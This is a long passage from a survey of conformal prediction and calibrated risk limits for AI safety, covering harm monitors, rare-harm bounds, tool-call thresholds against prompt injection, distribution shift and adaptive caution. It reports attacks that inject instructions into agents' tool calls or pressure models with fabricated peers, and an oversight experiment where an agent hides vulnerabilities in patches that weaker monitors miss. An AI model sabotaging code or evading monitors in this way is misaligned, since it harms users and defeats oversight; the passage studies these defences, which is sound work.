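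In the experiments, both rules kept false alarms within their limits on mathematical solutions and on harmful conversations. When they caught a wrong solution, they did so about halfway through. A more complex method, which trains a separate classifier for each step and tests the accumulated evidence, usually raised the alarm later.

The number of unsafe outputs the monitor caught depended on the verifier. On one dataset of harmful responses, a small model fine-tuned to detect harm token by token caught nearly all of them. On another, Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, caught fewer than 80%, though the two results differ in dataset as well as verifier. A direct comparison on mathematics also suggests that the verifier matters. At a false-alarm rate near 30%, a verifier trained to judge solution steps caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the generating model's own token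 probabilities, which require no extra computation, caught about half. Calibration kept the false-alarm rate steady in both cases, and the additional detections came from training.

Schirmer and colleagues can also limit missed harms by calibrating on unsafe outputs and choosing the lowest threshold that qualifies. This takes at least 19 unsafe examples for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. In their tests on mathematics, misses stayed within the limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms.

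A limit on missed harms caps the share of *unsafe* outputs that get through, which is more demanding than CORA's limit on harmful executions as a share of all proposals. With a 1% limit, CORA's rule may let through half of the harmful proposals if 2% of all proposals are harmful, and all of them if 1% are.

### Harms too rare to count

All of these rules need either examples of harm or enough harmless examples to show that harm is rare. For a well-trained model, collecting either can take an enormous number of tests. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues, 2025) studies how many responses a model gives to the same prompt before the first unsafe one, and notes that some prompts might need around a hundred million responses before an unsafe one becomes likely.

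The method borrows from survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. A regression model first predicts how many responses to each prompt it will take to get an unsafe one. The language model then generates responses to separate calibration prompts within a fixed budget, and a classifier checks them. Many prompts produce no unsafe response before their budget runs out, which shows only that the first one would come later. Calibration adjusts the predictions so that, for 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe response comes no earlier than predicted.

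Splitting the budget badly makes the result unstable, so Davidov and colleagues test each calibration prompt with a probability that is lower for prompts that need many responses, and give the tested prompts more weight to compensate. For example, a prompt with a one-in-two chance of being tested counts double. The guarantee weakens by a margin that grows with the largest weight. With a largest weight of 2, about 19,900 calibration prompts and a 10% chance of a bad calibration set, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points, so the proof guarantees about 86% instead of 90%.

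In a test with toxic sentence completions by a small Llama 3.2 model, measured coverage was close to 90%. But to stay within budget, the method capped its predictions below 2,400 responses. A prompt with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe response would have a 90% chance of staying safe for about 105,000 responses, far more than the capped method could predict. The guarantee is also marginal, so it does not apply separately to the prompts with the highest predictions, which an engineer would most like to trust.

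*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability of an unsafe response without sampling, using the probabilities that a language model computes for every possible next token. The program builds a tree of possible responses to a prompt, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a fixed test classifies each finished response as safe or unsafe. If the safe responses found so far have a total probability of 0.93, the unsafe ones 0.02 and the unfinished ones 0.05, then the probability of an unsafe response is between 2% and 7%. These bounds are certain for that model, prompt and test.

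The method is good at identifying prompts that often produce unsafe responses. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if its chance of an unsafe response is above 10%. Of 300 prompts meant to provoke toxic text, they proved 281 risky for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. A verifier that sampled responses under the same budget could prove this for 52.

The method is much less suited to showing that harm is very rare, because the many improbable responses together account for a large share of the probability. For the smallest model in the toxicity test, an average of 22% of the probability was still unresolved at the end, even though responses were at most 32 tokens long. To prove that an unsafe response has a probability below one in a million, the program would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. The computation required also grows with response length, which makes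 the method impractical for an agent that writes thousands of tokens. The bounds apply to one prompt at a time, so any statement about prompts in general again depends on a sample.

The usual evidence for a system as a whole is a long run of tests without a failure. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) computes an upper bound on the risk of unsafe text from a finite calibration set. With no failures in N independent tests, the bound reduces to 1 − δ^(1/N), the same as the exact binomial bound. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is roughly 3/N.

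| Tests without any harm | Upper bound on the harm rate, 95% confidence | Chance of seeing any harm if the true rate is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 33,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | about 3 in a million | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in a million | 95% |

A thousand clean tests therefore give almost no evidence about whether harm happens once in a hundred thousand actions or once in a hundred million, because a system with either rate would very probably pass them all. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. At a rate of one in a million, a service whose agents take ten million actions a day would cause about ten harmful actions daily.

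These counts assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that every harm is detected. *C-SafeGen* uses the same model to filter text and to score its risk, so the bound applies to that model's scores rather than to actual harm. If the model detects only half of the unsafe responses, three million tests without a recorded failure show only that the rate is below about two in a million. If it never detects a certain kind of harm, no number of tests will reveal that harm.

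## When a safe average hides unsafe tool calls

Many software agents act through *tool calls*, which are structured commands made up of named fields. An email call has fields for the recipient and the body, and a payment call has fields for the account and the amount. Suppose an agent fills in 10,000 fields. Of the 9,500 that carry little risk, such as the text of an email, 0.2% fail (19 fields). Of the 500 dangerous ones, such as account numbers, 10% fail (50 fields). The total is 69 failures, or 0.69%, so the agent meets an overall limit of 1% even though one in ten of the dangerous fields is wrong.

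If one kind of field makes up a share p of all fields, an overall limit of α allows a failure rate of up to α/p within that kind. Here account numbers make up 5% of fields, so the 1% overall limit allows an even higher failure rate among them, up to 20%. Tightening the overall limit to 0.05% would reduce the worst case for account numbers to 1%, but it would also apply the stricter limit to email bodies, which don't need it.

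### A threshold for each role

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sorts the fields of a tool call by role: target (where the action goes), credential (whose authority it uses), command, selector, control and content. A field fails if untrusted text, such as a web page the agent has read, changes its value against the user's intent and the system lets the value through. Each role has its own limit, and the engineer sets its threshold by applying conformal risk control to that role's calibration fields alone.

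A value's score is its similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system replaces the value with a trusted one or, if it can't, blocks the field or asks a person.

The data are recordings of six language models working on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo (banking, office, Slack and travel tasks) and InjecAgent. Some episodes contain injected instructions. The table shows the share of target fields that failed on AgentDojo, in one split of the data.

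| Model | No safeguard | One overall threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 4.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 35.7% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison is biased toward the separate thresholds, because the limit was 10% for the overall threshold but 1% for the target fields. Rahman and colleagues also compare four kinds of single threshold that they describe as calibrated to 1%. Depending on the kind, the worst result among the six models was between 3.2% and 21.2% of target fields let through, compared with 0.3% for separate thresholds. But for one of the four, the range across models (1.1% to 5.0%) matches the range in their appendix for an overall limit of 10%, so these limits may not have been equal either. The arithmetic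 proves that an overall limit can hide failures, but these figures don't reliably show how much it hides when the limits are equal.

The table also relies on a diagnostic score computed from the injected text itself, which a deployed system could not access. With the score described above, which does not require that access, target failures stayed at or below 0.2% for every model under a 2% limit.

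InjecAgent gives the clearest example of a misleading average. With GPT-4o-mini and an overall limit of 10%, only 2.9% of all fields failed, but the system let through every target field that the injected instructions had affected. With separate thresholds, it let through none of those fields.

This protection greatly reduced the number of completed tasks. Without a safeguard, the models completed 35.1% of tasks on average. When the system blocked suspicious calls, this fell to 27.4% with an overall threshold and 9.9% with separate ones. Replacing suspicious values instead of blocking the calls raised these rates to 35.0% and 25.2%. Separate thresholds also interfered with 30.6% of harmless fields, about twice as many as the overall threshold. All of these figures are estimates from recordings, so they don't account for what the agent would have done after an intervention.

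Some of this downside comes from small calibration sets. The number of target fields ranged from 145 to 531 across models. A 1% limit allows no failures in calibration with 145 fields and four with 531. Measured failure rates near zero suggest the thresholds were stricter than the limit required.

### Roles with too few examples

Each calibration set contained only 0 to 22 credential fields. Even with 22, conformal risk control can't support a limit below 1/23, or about 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pool credentials with targets and commands and use one threshold for all three. The pool is large enough for a 1% limit with every model, and no credential field failed in their tests.

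Pooling brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. If 20 of the 500 fields in a pool are credentials, a 1% limit on the pool allows up to 25% of credentials to fail. Rahman and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the pool, not credentials alone. A separate 1% limit for credentials, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 credential fields. All six models together supplied about 91, enough for a limit of roughly 3%.

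The failure rate for each role is still an average, because it counts fields that the injected instructions never touched. The instructions affected 85% to 94% of target fields in these data, so including the untouched fields made little difference. Attacks are rarer in ordinary use, where the limit would have the same weakness as CORA's limit per proposal. Calibrating only on affected fields would remove that weakness. The guarantee also covers only field values, and an agent can still do harm by choosing the wrong tool or leaving out a step.

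### No useful guarantee for every single input

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why dividing the data ever more finely fails to give each input its own guarantee. In their example, a doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. If the ranges have 95% coverage on average, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as at most one patient in twenty is that young.

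Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman proved that 95% coverage for each individual patient cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions. The argument is roughly this. Suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage at every input, whatever the source of the data. Now imagine a second source that is identical to the first except in a tiny region around one input, x, where the outcome always equals some number y. If the region is small enough, calibration sets from the two sources will almost always look the same, so the method will produce the same range at x. For the guarantee to hold on the second source, the range must contain y at least 95% of the time, so it must contain y nearly as often on the first. Since y could be any number, the range must include each number about 95% of the time, which makes its average width infinite.

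One method that meets the promise ignores the patient. It randomly returns either every possible outcome, with 95% probability, or nothing. Doing better requires an assumption, such as that similar patients have similar outcomes, which lets a method learn from neighbouring cases as the data grow. The proof applies only where exact inputs almost never recur. An input that comes up hundreds of times can have its own calibration set.

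Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage of at least 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A method can meet it simply by missing at most αδ of all cases, because even if every miss falls in one group of share δ, the miss rate in that group is at most α. For 90% coverage in every group of at least 5%, this approach requires an overall miss rate of at most 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or at least 99.5% coverage.

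Their main theorem is that no method can do essentially better. Let L(q) be the smallest average width that achieves coverage q when the true distribution is known. Then any method with the group guarantee has an average width of at least the smallest value, over all c between 0 and 1, of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ)

At c = 1, this is the width needed for 99.5% coverage. Lower values of c describe methods that sometimes return an empty set and compensate with wider sets otherwise. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere, c = 1 gives the minimum, and the ranges are about 71% wider than ordinary 90% ranges. With heavier tails, the difference can be much larger.

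The demand is so hard to meet because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think to define, such as the patients the model gets wrong.

### Groups chosen in advance

The theorem still allows guarantees for a short list of groups that the engineer names beforehand. If the groups do not overlap, each can have its own threshold, a method known as *Mondrian conformal prediction*. The thresholds for tool-call roles use this method to limit failures instead of guaranteeing coverage.

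Overlapping groups are harder to handle because each of a person's groups may need a different threshold. A 22-year-old woman with diabetes, for example, belongs to at least three. Barber and colleagues use the largest threshold among a person's groups, which is valid but can make the sets much too wide. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead fit a base threshold plus an adjustment for each group. A base threshold of 0.60 might rise by 0.10 for patients under 25 and by 0.05 for patients with diabetes, so a patient in both groups gets 0.75. The fit uses quantile regression with an allowance for the unseen case, as does Cherian and colleagues' filter for medical answers, which builds on this method. Coverage is then at least 1 − α within every listed group.

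Without the allowance, plain quantile regression can fall well short of its target coverage. Gibbs and colleagues found severe undercoverage in a simulation with 40 overlapping groups, even with calibration sets that many people would consider large. Duchi proves plain quantile regression is minimax optimal for this task, meaning that no method has a better worst-case guarantee. Both results hold because even the best possible guarantee can be weak when there are many groups and not enough data.

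The data requirements grow quickly. Gibbs and colleagues' method can exceed the target coverage in a group, which makes its sets wider than necessary, by up to

number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of the population)

With ten groups and 999 calibration examples, this bound is 20 percentage points for a group with a 5% share. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so with a 90% target the bound does not usefully limit how wide the sets can be. With 9,999 examples, the bound is two points. A randomised version of the method removes the excess coverage, but it adds no information about a group with very few calibration examples.

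Setting a separate threshold for each group runs into the same shortage of examples. A random sample of 1,000 examples contains about 50 from a group with a 5% share. With only 50 examples, true coverage within the group varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, compared with one point for the whole population. Getting 1,000 examples from the group takes about 20,000 random ones, unless the engineer can seek out its members directly. Even with enough examples, separate thresholds don't protect a group that nobody listed.

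### A prediction set is not a patient's own risk

Some medical writing credits conformal prediction with a guarantee for each individual, which the theorems rule out. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, cites a *Nature Medicine* commentary that began from the fact that each patient is unique and recommended conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty".

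The 90% describes the procedure across patients. It is easily misread as applying to each patient, because the method uses the patient's own data and usually gives harder cases larger sets. For example, 600 of 1,000 patients might get a set with a single diagnosis, and the other 400 a set with several. If the single diagnosis is right for 510 of the 600, and the larger sets contain the right one for 390 of the 400, overall coverage is exactly 90%, but single diagnoses are right only 85% of the time. A set containing "heartburn" and "heart attack" also doesn't give the probability of a heart attack, which is what the patient most needs to know.

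Hullman also warns against the opposite error of dismissing the whole family of methods because the simplest one guarantees only an average. Other methods provide guarantees for groups or for particular diagnoses, and a hospital can use them if it has the data.

### Whether average guarantees help with decisions

The computer scientist Ben Recht has argued, in a series of blog posts discussed in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (Hullman, 2024), that guarantees of this kind are of little use to someone making a decision. He argues that a person deciding about one patient wants to know about that patient, but the guarantee is about the algorithm's record. Acting on the predictions also changes the data, so later patients are no longer exchangeable with earlier ones. He also argues that researchers pay too much attention to coverage and too little to the width of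 the sets, since two data points are enough to guarantee 95% coverage if width does not matter.

Recht's most interesting objection is that when mistakes can be corrected, a single best prediction followed by correction is enough for nearly optimal decisions. He writes, "What matters is whether you can do something when your predictions are wrong." For example, a doctor who prescribes the wrong drug can often see that it isn't working and switch.

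In *On conformal prediction*, written as a reply, Cherian splits the complaint about averages in two. The first part is about averaging over calibration sets, and he answers that a reasonably large calibration set keeps the variation small. The second is about averaging over individuals. He leaves that for a later post, but asks whether coverage for each input is even a sensible goal. Given every pixel of a photograph, there is usually nothing random left about what it shows. The prediction set either contains the right label or it doesn't, so "90% coverage for this photograph" has no clear meaning.

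This is a good answer to the demand for individual guarantees in image labelling. It works less well for a drug's effect on blood pressure, which stays uncertain however much the doctor knows about the patient. It also doesn't address the concern about the patients under 25, because a group has a real failure rate whether or not individual probabilities make sense. The method for groups that Cherian developed with Gibbs and Candès is a better answer to that concern.

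Hullman accepts Recht's list of limitations but not his conclusion. She argues that no method captures all the uncertainty in a prediction, so a method's value depends on how people use it and what they would use instead. A hurried doctor who sees three candidate diagnoses may recognise one they would have missed if shown only a single suggestion, and this could help even if the stated coverage is somewhat inaccurate. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

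An image-labelling experiment by Zhang and Kamali from Hullman's lab, which she discusses in *conformal prediction and people*, supports her only in part. On distorted images unlike the model's training data, prediction sets designed for 95% coverage contained the right label somewhat more than 80% of the time, while a list of the model's ten most likely labels contained it about 70% of the time. The sets still helped people slightly with such images, although some had over 100 entries. But the sets for the images that participants saw still had 95% coverage, so the experiment did not test whether people benefit from a set whose guarantee has failed. Hullman says that she would have liked to include such cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, a 2025 paper she co-wrote, still calls the value of prediction sets for human decisions "elusive", because it is unclear how coverage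 guarantees relate to decision makers' goals and strategies.

Recht's point about correction is strongest where mistakes do little harm and are quickly visible, as with a draft email that the user reads before sending. It is much weaker for a transfer to the wrong account, which the bank may not be able to reverse. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who commented on Hullman's first post, makes a similar distinction between a stream of small decisions and one large one. His example is a forecast that a candidate will win 49% of the vote, give or take three points. Reducing that forecast to a prediction that the candidate will lose discards most of its information.

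The usefulness of an average also depends on who is deciding. A bank that runs a payment agent bears the losses from all its transfers, so it can use a limit on the failure rate of account fields to judge roughly what to expect, but not an overall limit that includes email text. For a clerk who has to approve one large transfer, even the limit on account fields helps little, and checking the account number with the recipient helps far more.

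## When deployment no longer resembles the calibration data

A threshold limits errors only while new cases resemble the calibration examples, and new cases can differ from those examples even when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then tested the models on questions from the same collections, but added a fabricated conversation in which six other models all chose the same wrong answer.

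### Wrong answers from fabricated peers

The main test used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2). The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. The nonconformity score was one minus the answer's probability, and the target was 90% coverage. Each fabricated peer's message was one line, such as "I think this answer is (B)."

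Coverage was 90.0% when the models answered alone and 73.9% when the peers all gave the same wrong answer. It rose to about 94% when the peers disagreed with each other or all gave the right answer. In a wider test with six models and seven kinds of task, coverage was 69.8% when the peers all gave the same wrong answer.

Setting a separate threshold for each model didn't solve the problem. With these thresholds, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama, 74% for Mistral and 90% for Gemma. These models are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to newer ones. But larger size didn't prevent the drop in this study, where coverage fell to 63% for the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B.

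The coverage proof fails at the step that ranks the new score among the calibration scores. The new score is equally likely to have any rank only if the same fixed function of the question produces all n + 1 scores. The peers' messages are part of the prompt, so they change the probabilities the model assigns to answers to the same question. The scores are therefore no longer exchangeable, even though the questions still are, and the correct answer's score exceeds the threshold too often.

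Hu and Su illustrate this with a prediction set that includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.42. When a model answers alone, it assigns the correct option a probability of 0.55, so the set contains it. After reading its peers' messages, the model assigns 0.25 to the correct option and 0.70 to the wrong one, so the set contains only the wrong answer. Without fresh labels, nobody can tell this set from one that contains only the right answer.

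This matters most for systems that act whenever one option is left, as KnowNo does. Hu and Su applied such a rule to the averaged probabilities of their four models. In 12% of the questions where pressure changed the top answer from right to wrong, only the wrong answer was left in the set, so the system would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71%.

An attacker can also sharply reduce coverage on some questions while keeping overall coverage close to its target. When Hu and Su put pressure only on the 10% of questions where the models were least confident, coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, while overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 86.0%.

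### How far coverage can fall

A general bound applies to any such change, including a change to the model itself. It uses *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Let d be the distance between the distributions of correct answers' scores in calibration and in deployment. Coverage is the probability that the correct answer's score is at or below the threshold. This probability can differ by at most d between calibration and deployment, so coverage in deployment is at least 1 − α − d. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give this argument, including the average over calibration sets. With a 90% target and d = 0.05, coverage is at least 85%. Conversely, the 16-point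 drop in Hu and Su's test shows that the peers moved the score distribution by at least 0.16.

The bound can be very pessimistic because total variation distance counts every kind of difference between the distributions, while coverage depends only on how much of each distribution lies below a threshold. The largest difference in that amount across all thresholds is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, which is never larger than the total variation distance and often much smaller. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example where a total-variation bound guarantees nothing, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version supports an interval with 90% coverage.

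Neither distance is easy to measure in deployment, because both depend on the scores of correct answers, which can't be found without labels. The direction of the change is also unknown in advance. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a quantity whose noise changes over time. Intervals from old data miss too often if the noise grows and are wider than necessary if it shrinks.

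### Weighting by a known change in the inputs

*Covariate shift* has an exact remedy. In this kind of change, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the relation between input and answer stays the same. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration example by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as common that input is in deployment as in calibration.

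Suppose the 500 calibration examples are 400 routine questions and 100 hard ones. At the ordinary threshold, 16 routine examples (4%) and 33 hard ones (33%) are misses, for an overall error rate of 9.8%. If half the questions in deployment are hard, the error rate would be about 18.5%, the average of 4% and 33%.

Routine questions make up 80% of the calibration set and 50% of deployment, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Each hard question gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A new hard question also has a weight of 2.5 and is counted as a miss as a precaution. The total weight is 502.5, so a 10% error rate allows misses with a combined weight of 50.25. The threshold has to rise until, for example, only 8 routine and 17 hard examples exceed it, because 8 × 0.625 + 17 × 2.5 + 2.5 = 50.

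Coverage is then at least 90% again, under three conditions:

- The relation between inputs and answers has not changed.
- Every kind of input that occurs in deployment could also have occurred in calibration.
- The engineer knows the likelihood ratio, or can estimate it accurately from a large number of unlabelled inputs.

A similar method handles *label shift*, where the classes change in frequency but the inputs within each class look the same as before.

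Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. When they resampled the test data to create a covariate shift, ordinary conformal prediction had 82.2% coverage. Weighted conformal prediction with the true weights had 90.8% coverage, but its coverage varied more across data splits because a few heavily weighted examples largely determine the threshold.

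A common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples is (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). In the example above, it gives 320 instead of 500. High-probability guarantees can weaken far more. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where one region of inputs is about 21 times as common in deployment as in calibration. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then only as tight as it would be with a calibration set 21 times smaller.

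Weighting does nothing against the fabricated peers, because the questions are equally common in both settings and every weight is therefore 1. Counting the conversation as part of the input doesn't help either, since no calibration example contains one, which violates the second condition. Hu and Su add that the attacker can change the conversation at any time, so there is no stable distribution to compare with.

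### Recalibrating on newer labels

A more direct remedy is to label examples from the new setting and compute a new threshold. When Hu and Su calibrated on answers given under pressure, coverage returned to 90.0%. But the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system could act alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% without pressure. Recalibrating for Chen and colleagues' planted false claims had similar drawbacks.

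Hu and Su argue that this repair requires knowing which questions the attacker will target. An engineer could instead use the looser threshold for every question. That would probably keep coverage high on the untargeted questions too, but it would widen their sets. The looser threshold would also protect only against pressure no stronger than that in the calibration data.

When data change gradually, old labels still carry some information. Barber and colleagues give recent examples more weight, using weights fixed in advance. For independent examples, they prove that coverage falls short of its target by at most twice the weighted average distance between the calibration examples and the new case.

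Suppose there are 1,000 calibration examples, and each step back in time adds 0.0001 to the total variation distance from the present. With equal weights, the bound allows a coverage loss of about 10 percentage points. If each example gets 99% of the weight of the next newer one, the bound allows a loss of about 2 points. The threshold is less stable, however, because the 1,000 weighted examples carry about as much information as 200 equally weighted ones.

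The guarantee still holds with these weights if the data turn out to be exchangeable. But an engineer cannot compute the bound without knowing how fast the data change, so choosing the weight schedule requires judgement about the application.

### Updating after every case

If the correct answer arrives soon after each prediction, the system can keep adjusting its threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate in the conformal formula with a working rate α(t), which changes after every case:

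α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t))

Here α is the target error rate, error(t) is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which makes the next set larger. A covered case raises it slightly. With a 10% target and γ = 0.005, the value used in the paper, a miss lowers the rate by 0.0045 and a covered case raises it by 0.0005. Here are four updates with 500 calibration scores:

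| Case | Working rate α(t) | Score used as threshold | Result | Next working rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 451st smallest | covered | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 451st smallest | missed | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | 453rd smallest | missed | 0.0915 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | 456th smallest | covered | 0.0920 |

The fifth case uses the 455th smallest score.

This procedure controls the long-run error rate for any sequence of cases, even one that an attacker chooses. If the working rate falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer, so the next case cannot be a miss. The rate therefore never falls below −γ. Starting from 0.1, it can fall by at most 0.105 in total, which is 21 steps of 0.005. It follows that the number of misses can never exceed 10% of the cases by more than 21. After 1,000 cases there are at most 121 misses, and after 10,000 at most 1,021. (The published bound is wider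 because it also limits how far the error rate can fall below the target.)

The guarantee covers the long-run error rate but does not limit the chance of an error on the next case. After a sudden change, the prediction sets can miss 23 times in a row before they expand to include every possible answer. A larger step size speeds up the response but makes the set sizes vary more. An attacker who cannot raise the long-run error rate can still choose which cases the errors fall on.

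Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting how strongly stock prices would move each day. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed working rate led to far too many misses during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method kept its average coverage over two-year periods close to 90%. Prices suit this method because the correct answer is known the next day. A hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and for some patients it may never learn.

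### Adjusting how cautiously an agent acts

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that applies the same kind of update to decisions instead of prediction sets. In one of its examples, a simulated robot crosses a crowd. A single number determines how strongly the robot avoids people, and the system adjusts that number according to how close the robot has recently come to them. When the step size of these adjustments was too small, the robot adapted too slowly and collided with people.

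Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the theory to let weaker models restrain a stronger agent. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility. One of them is a *baseline* that the designer assumes to be harmless, such as doing nothing. Several overseer models score every action, and an action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's. The system picks the action with the highest value of

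utility − λ × penalty

where λ is the level of caution. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the caution:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(loss(t) − α)

Here η is the step size and α is the average loss the user tolerates. The proof requires that losses stop at some level of caution. This system meets that requirement if every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty, because a large enough λ then makes the agent choose the baseline every time.

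Suppose a coding agent can submit either a thorough patch, with a utility of 1.0 and a penalty of 1.4, or a minimal patch, which is the baseline and has a utility of 0.3. The agent submits the thorough patch whenever λ is below 0.5. Suppose also that the thorough patch always contains a security hole, the target is 5%, η is 0.3, and λ starts at 0.

The first harmful patch raises λ to 0.285 and the second raises it to 0.57, so the agent switches to minimal patches. Each minimal patch lowers λ by 0.015, so λ is 0.495 after five of them. The agent then submits a third harmful patch, which raises λ to 0.78. From then on, 19 minimal patches follow every harmful one, so the rate of harm is exactly the 5% target. The update holds the rate near the target but does not push it towards zero.

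For any sequence of tasks, the average loss over T actions is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is the level at which the agent always chooses the baseline. In the example, λ* is 0.5, so after 300 tasks the average loss can exceed the target by at most 0.9 percentage points.

Overman and Bayati tested the system on 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, and for about half the issues it had instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough one. Ten overseers based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

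| Rule | Vulnerable patches accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rate stayed near or below the target, but the benefit was small. With a 5% target, the system solved about seven more issues than it would have with minimal patches alone but accepted 15 vulnerable patches, a trade few software teams would want. The overseers' scores apparently did not separate vulnerable patches from sound ones well enough to allow many more of the thorough patches.

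The method also depends on observing the losses. In the experiment, the researchers knew which patches were vulnerable because they had ordered the vulnerabilities themselves. In ordinary use, a hidden vulnerability might not come to light for years, and the system would become less cautious in the meantime. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the observed losses and delays of limited length weaken the bound only moderately, but this proof does not cover a type of harm that nobody detects. They also note that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since it becomes more cautious only after a loss has occurred.

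### Coverage for each class without new labels

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that unlabelled inputs from the new setting, though usually easy to collect, are not in general enough to repair the thresholds. Their goal is coverage within each class, so that a system detects 90% of fractures and 90% of sprains, not just 90% of injuries overall.

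If a hospital replaces its scanner, the new images may often be blurry, and the model may give "fracture" a low probability on every blurry one. The blurry images might show no fractures or many. The old labelled images and the new unlabelled ones would be identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these data must return the same prediction sets. To cover the fractures if there are many, it has to include "fracture" in the sets for many blurry images, which makes those sets needlessly large if there are none.

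The proof allows any relation between the old and new settings. If the engineer has good reason to assume covariate shift or label shift, unlabelled inputs can be enough.

Han and colleagues compared a shared threshold with separate thresholds for each class, calibrating all of them on old labels with a 90% target. Each cell lists the figure for the shared threshold first, then the figure for separate thresholds.

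| Change | Overall coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions, new people | 88.1%, 88.1% | 69.9%, 77.2% | 3.85, 4.74 |
| Recorded actions, new dataset and sensors | 50.1%, 49.4% | 0%, 0.1% | 0.72, 0.75 |
| Clip art to photographs (Office-Home) | 98.1%, 97.4% | 19.2%, 86.4% | 1.56, 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs (DomainNet) | 97.2%, 94.5% | 45.6%, 61.7% | 4.88, 13.93 |

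With a shared threshold, overall coverage was still 98% after the images changed from clip art to photographs, but coverage for the worst class was 19%. Using a separate threshold for each class restored most of that class's coverage, but barely helped when the sensors changed. Han and colleagues point out that the old thresholds can't be used to predict which of these will happen.

Enough new labels solve the problem. With 60 classes, setting useful per-class thresholds takes at least 74 labelled examples of each class, or 4,440 in total, for 90% coverage and 95% confidence that every class meets its target. Collecting 74 examples of a class that makes up one in a thousand inputs means labelling about 74,000 random inputs.

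### Corrected confidence can become worse

Recalibrating a model's stated confidence has a similar weakness. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six image classifiers with correction methods such as temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by one number fitted on held-out data. On ordinary photographs, recalibration reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the ConvNeXt model from 0.094 to 0.016.

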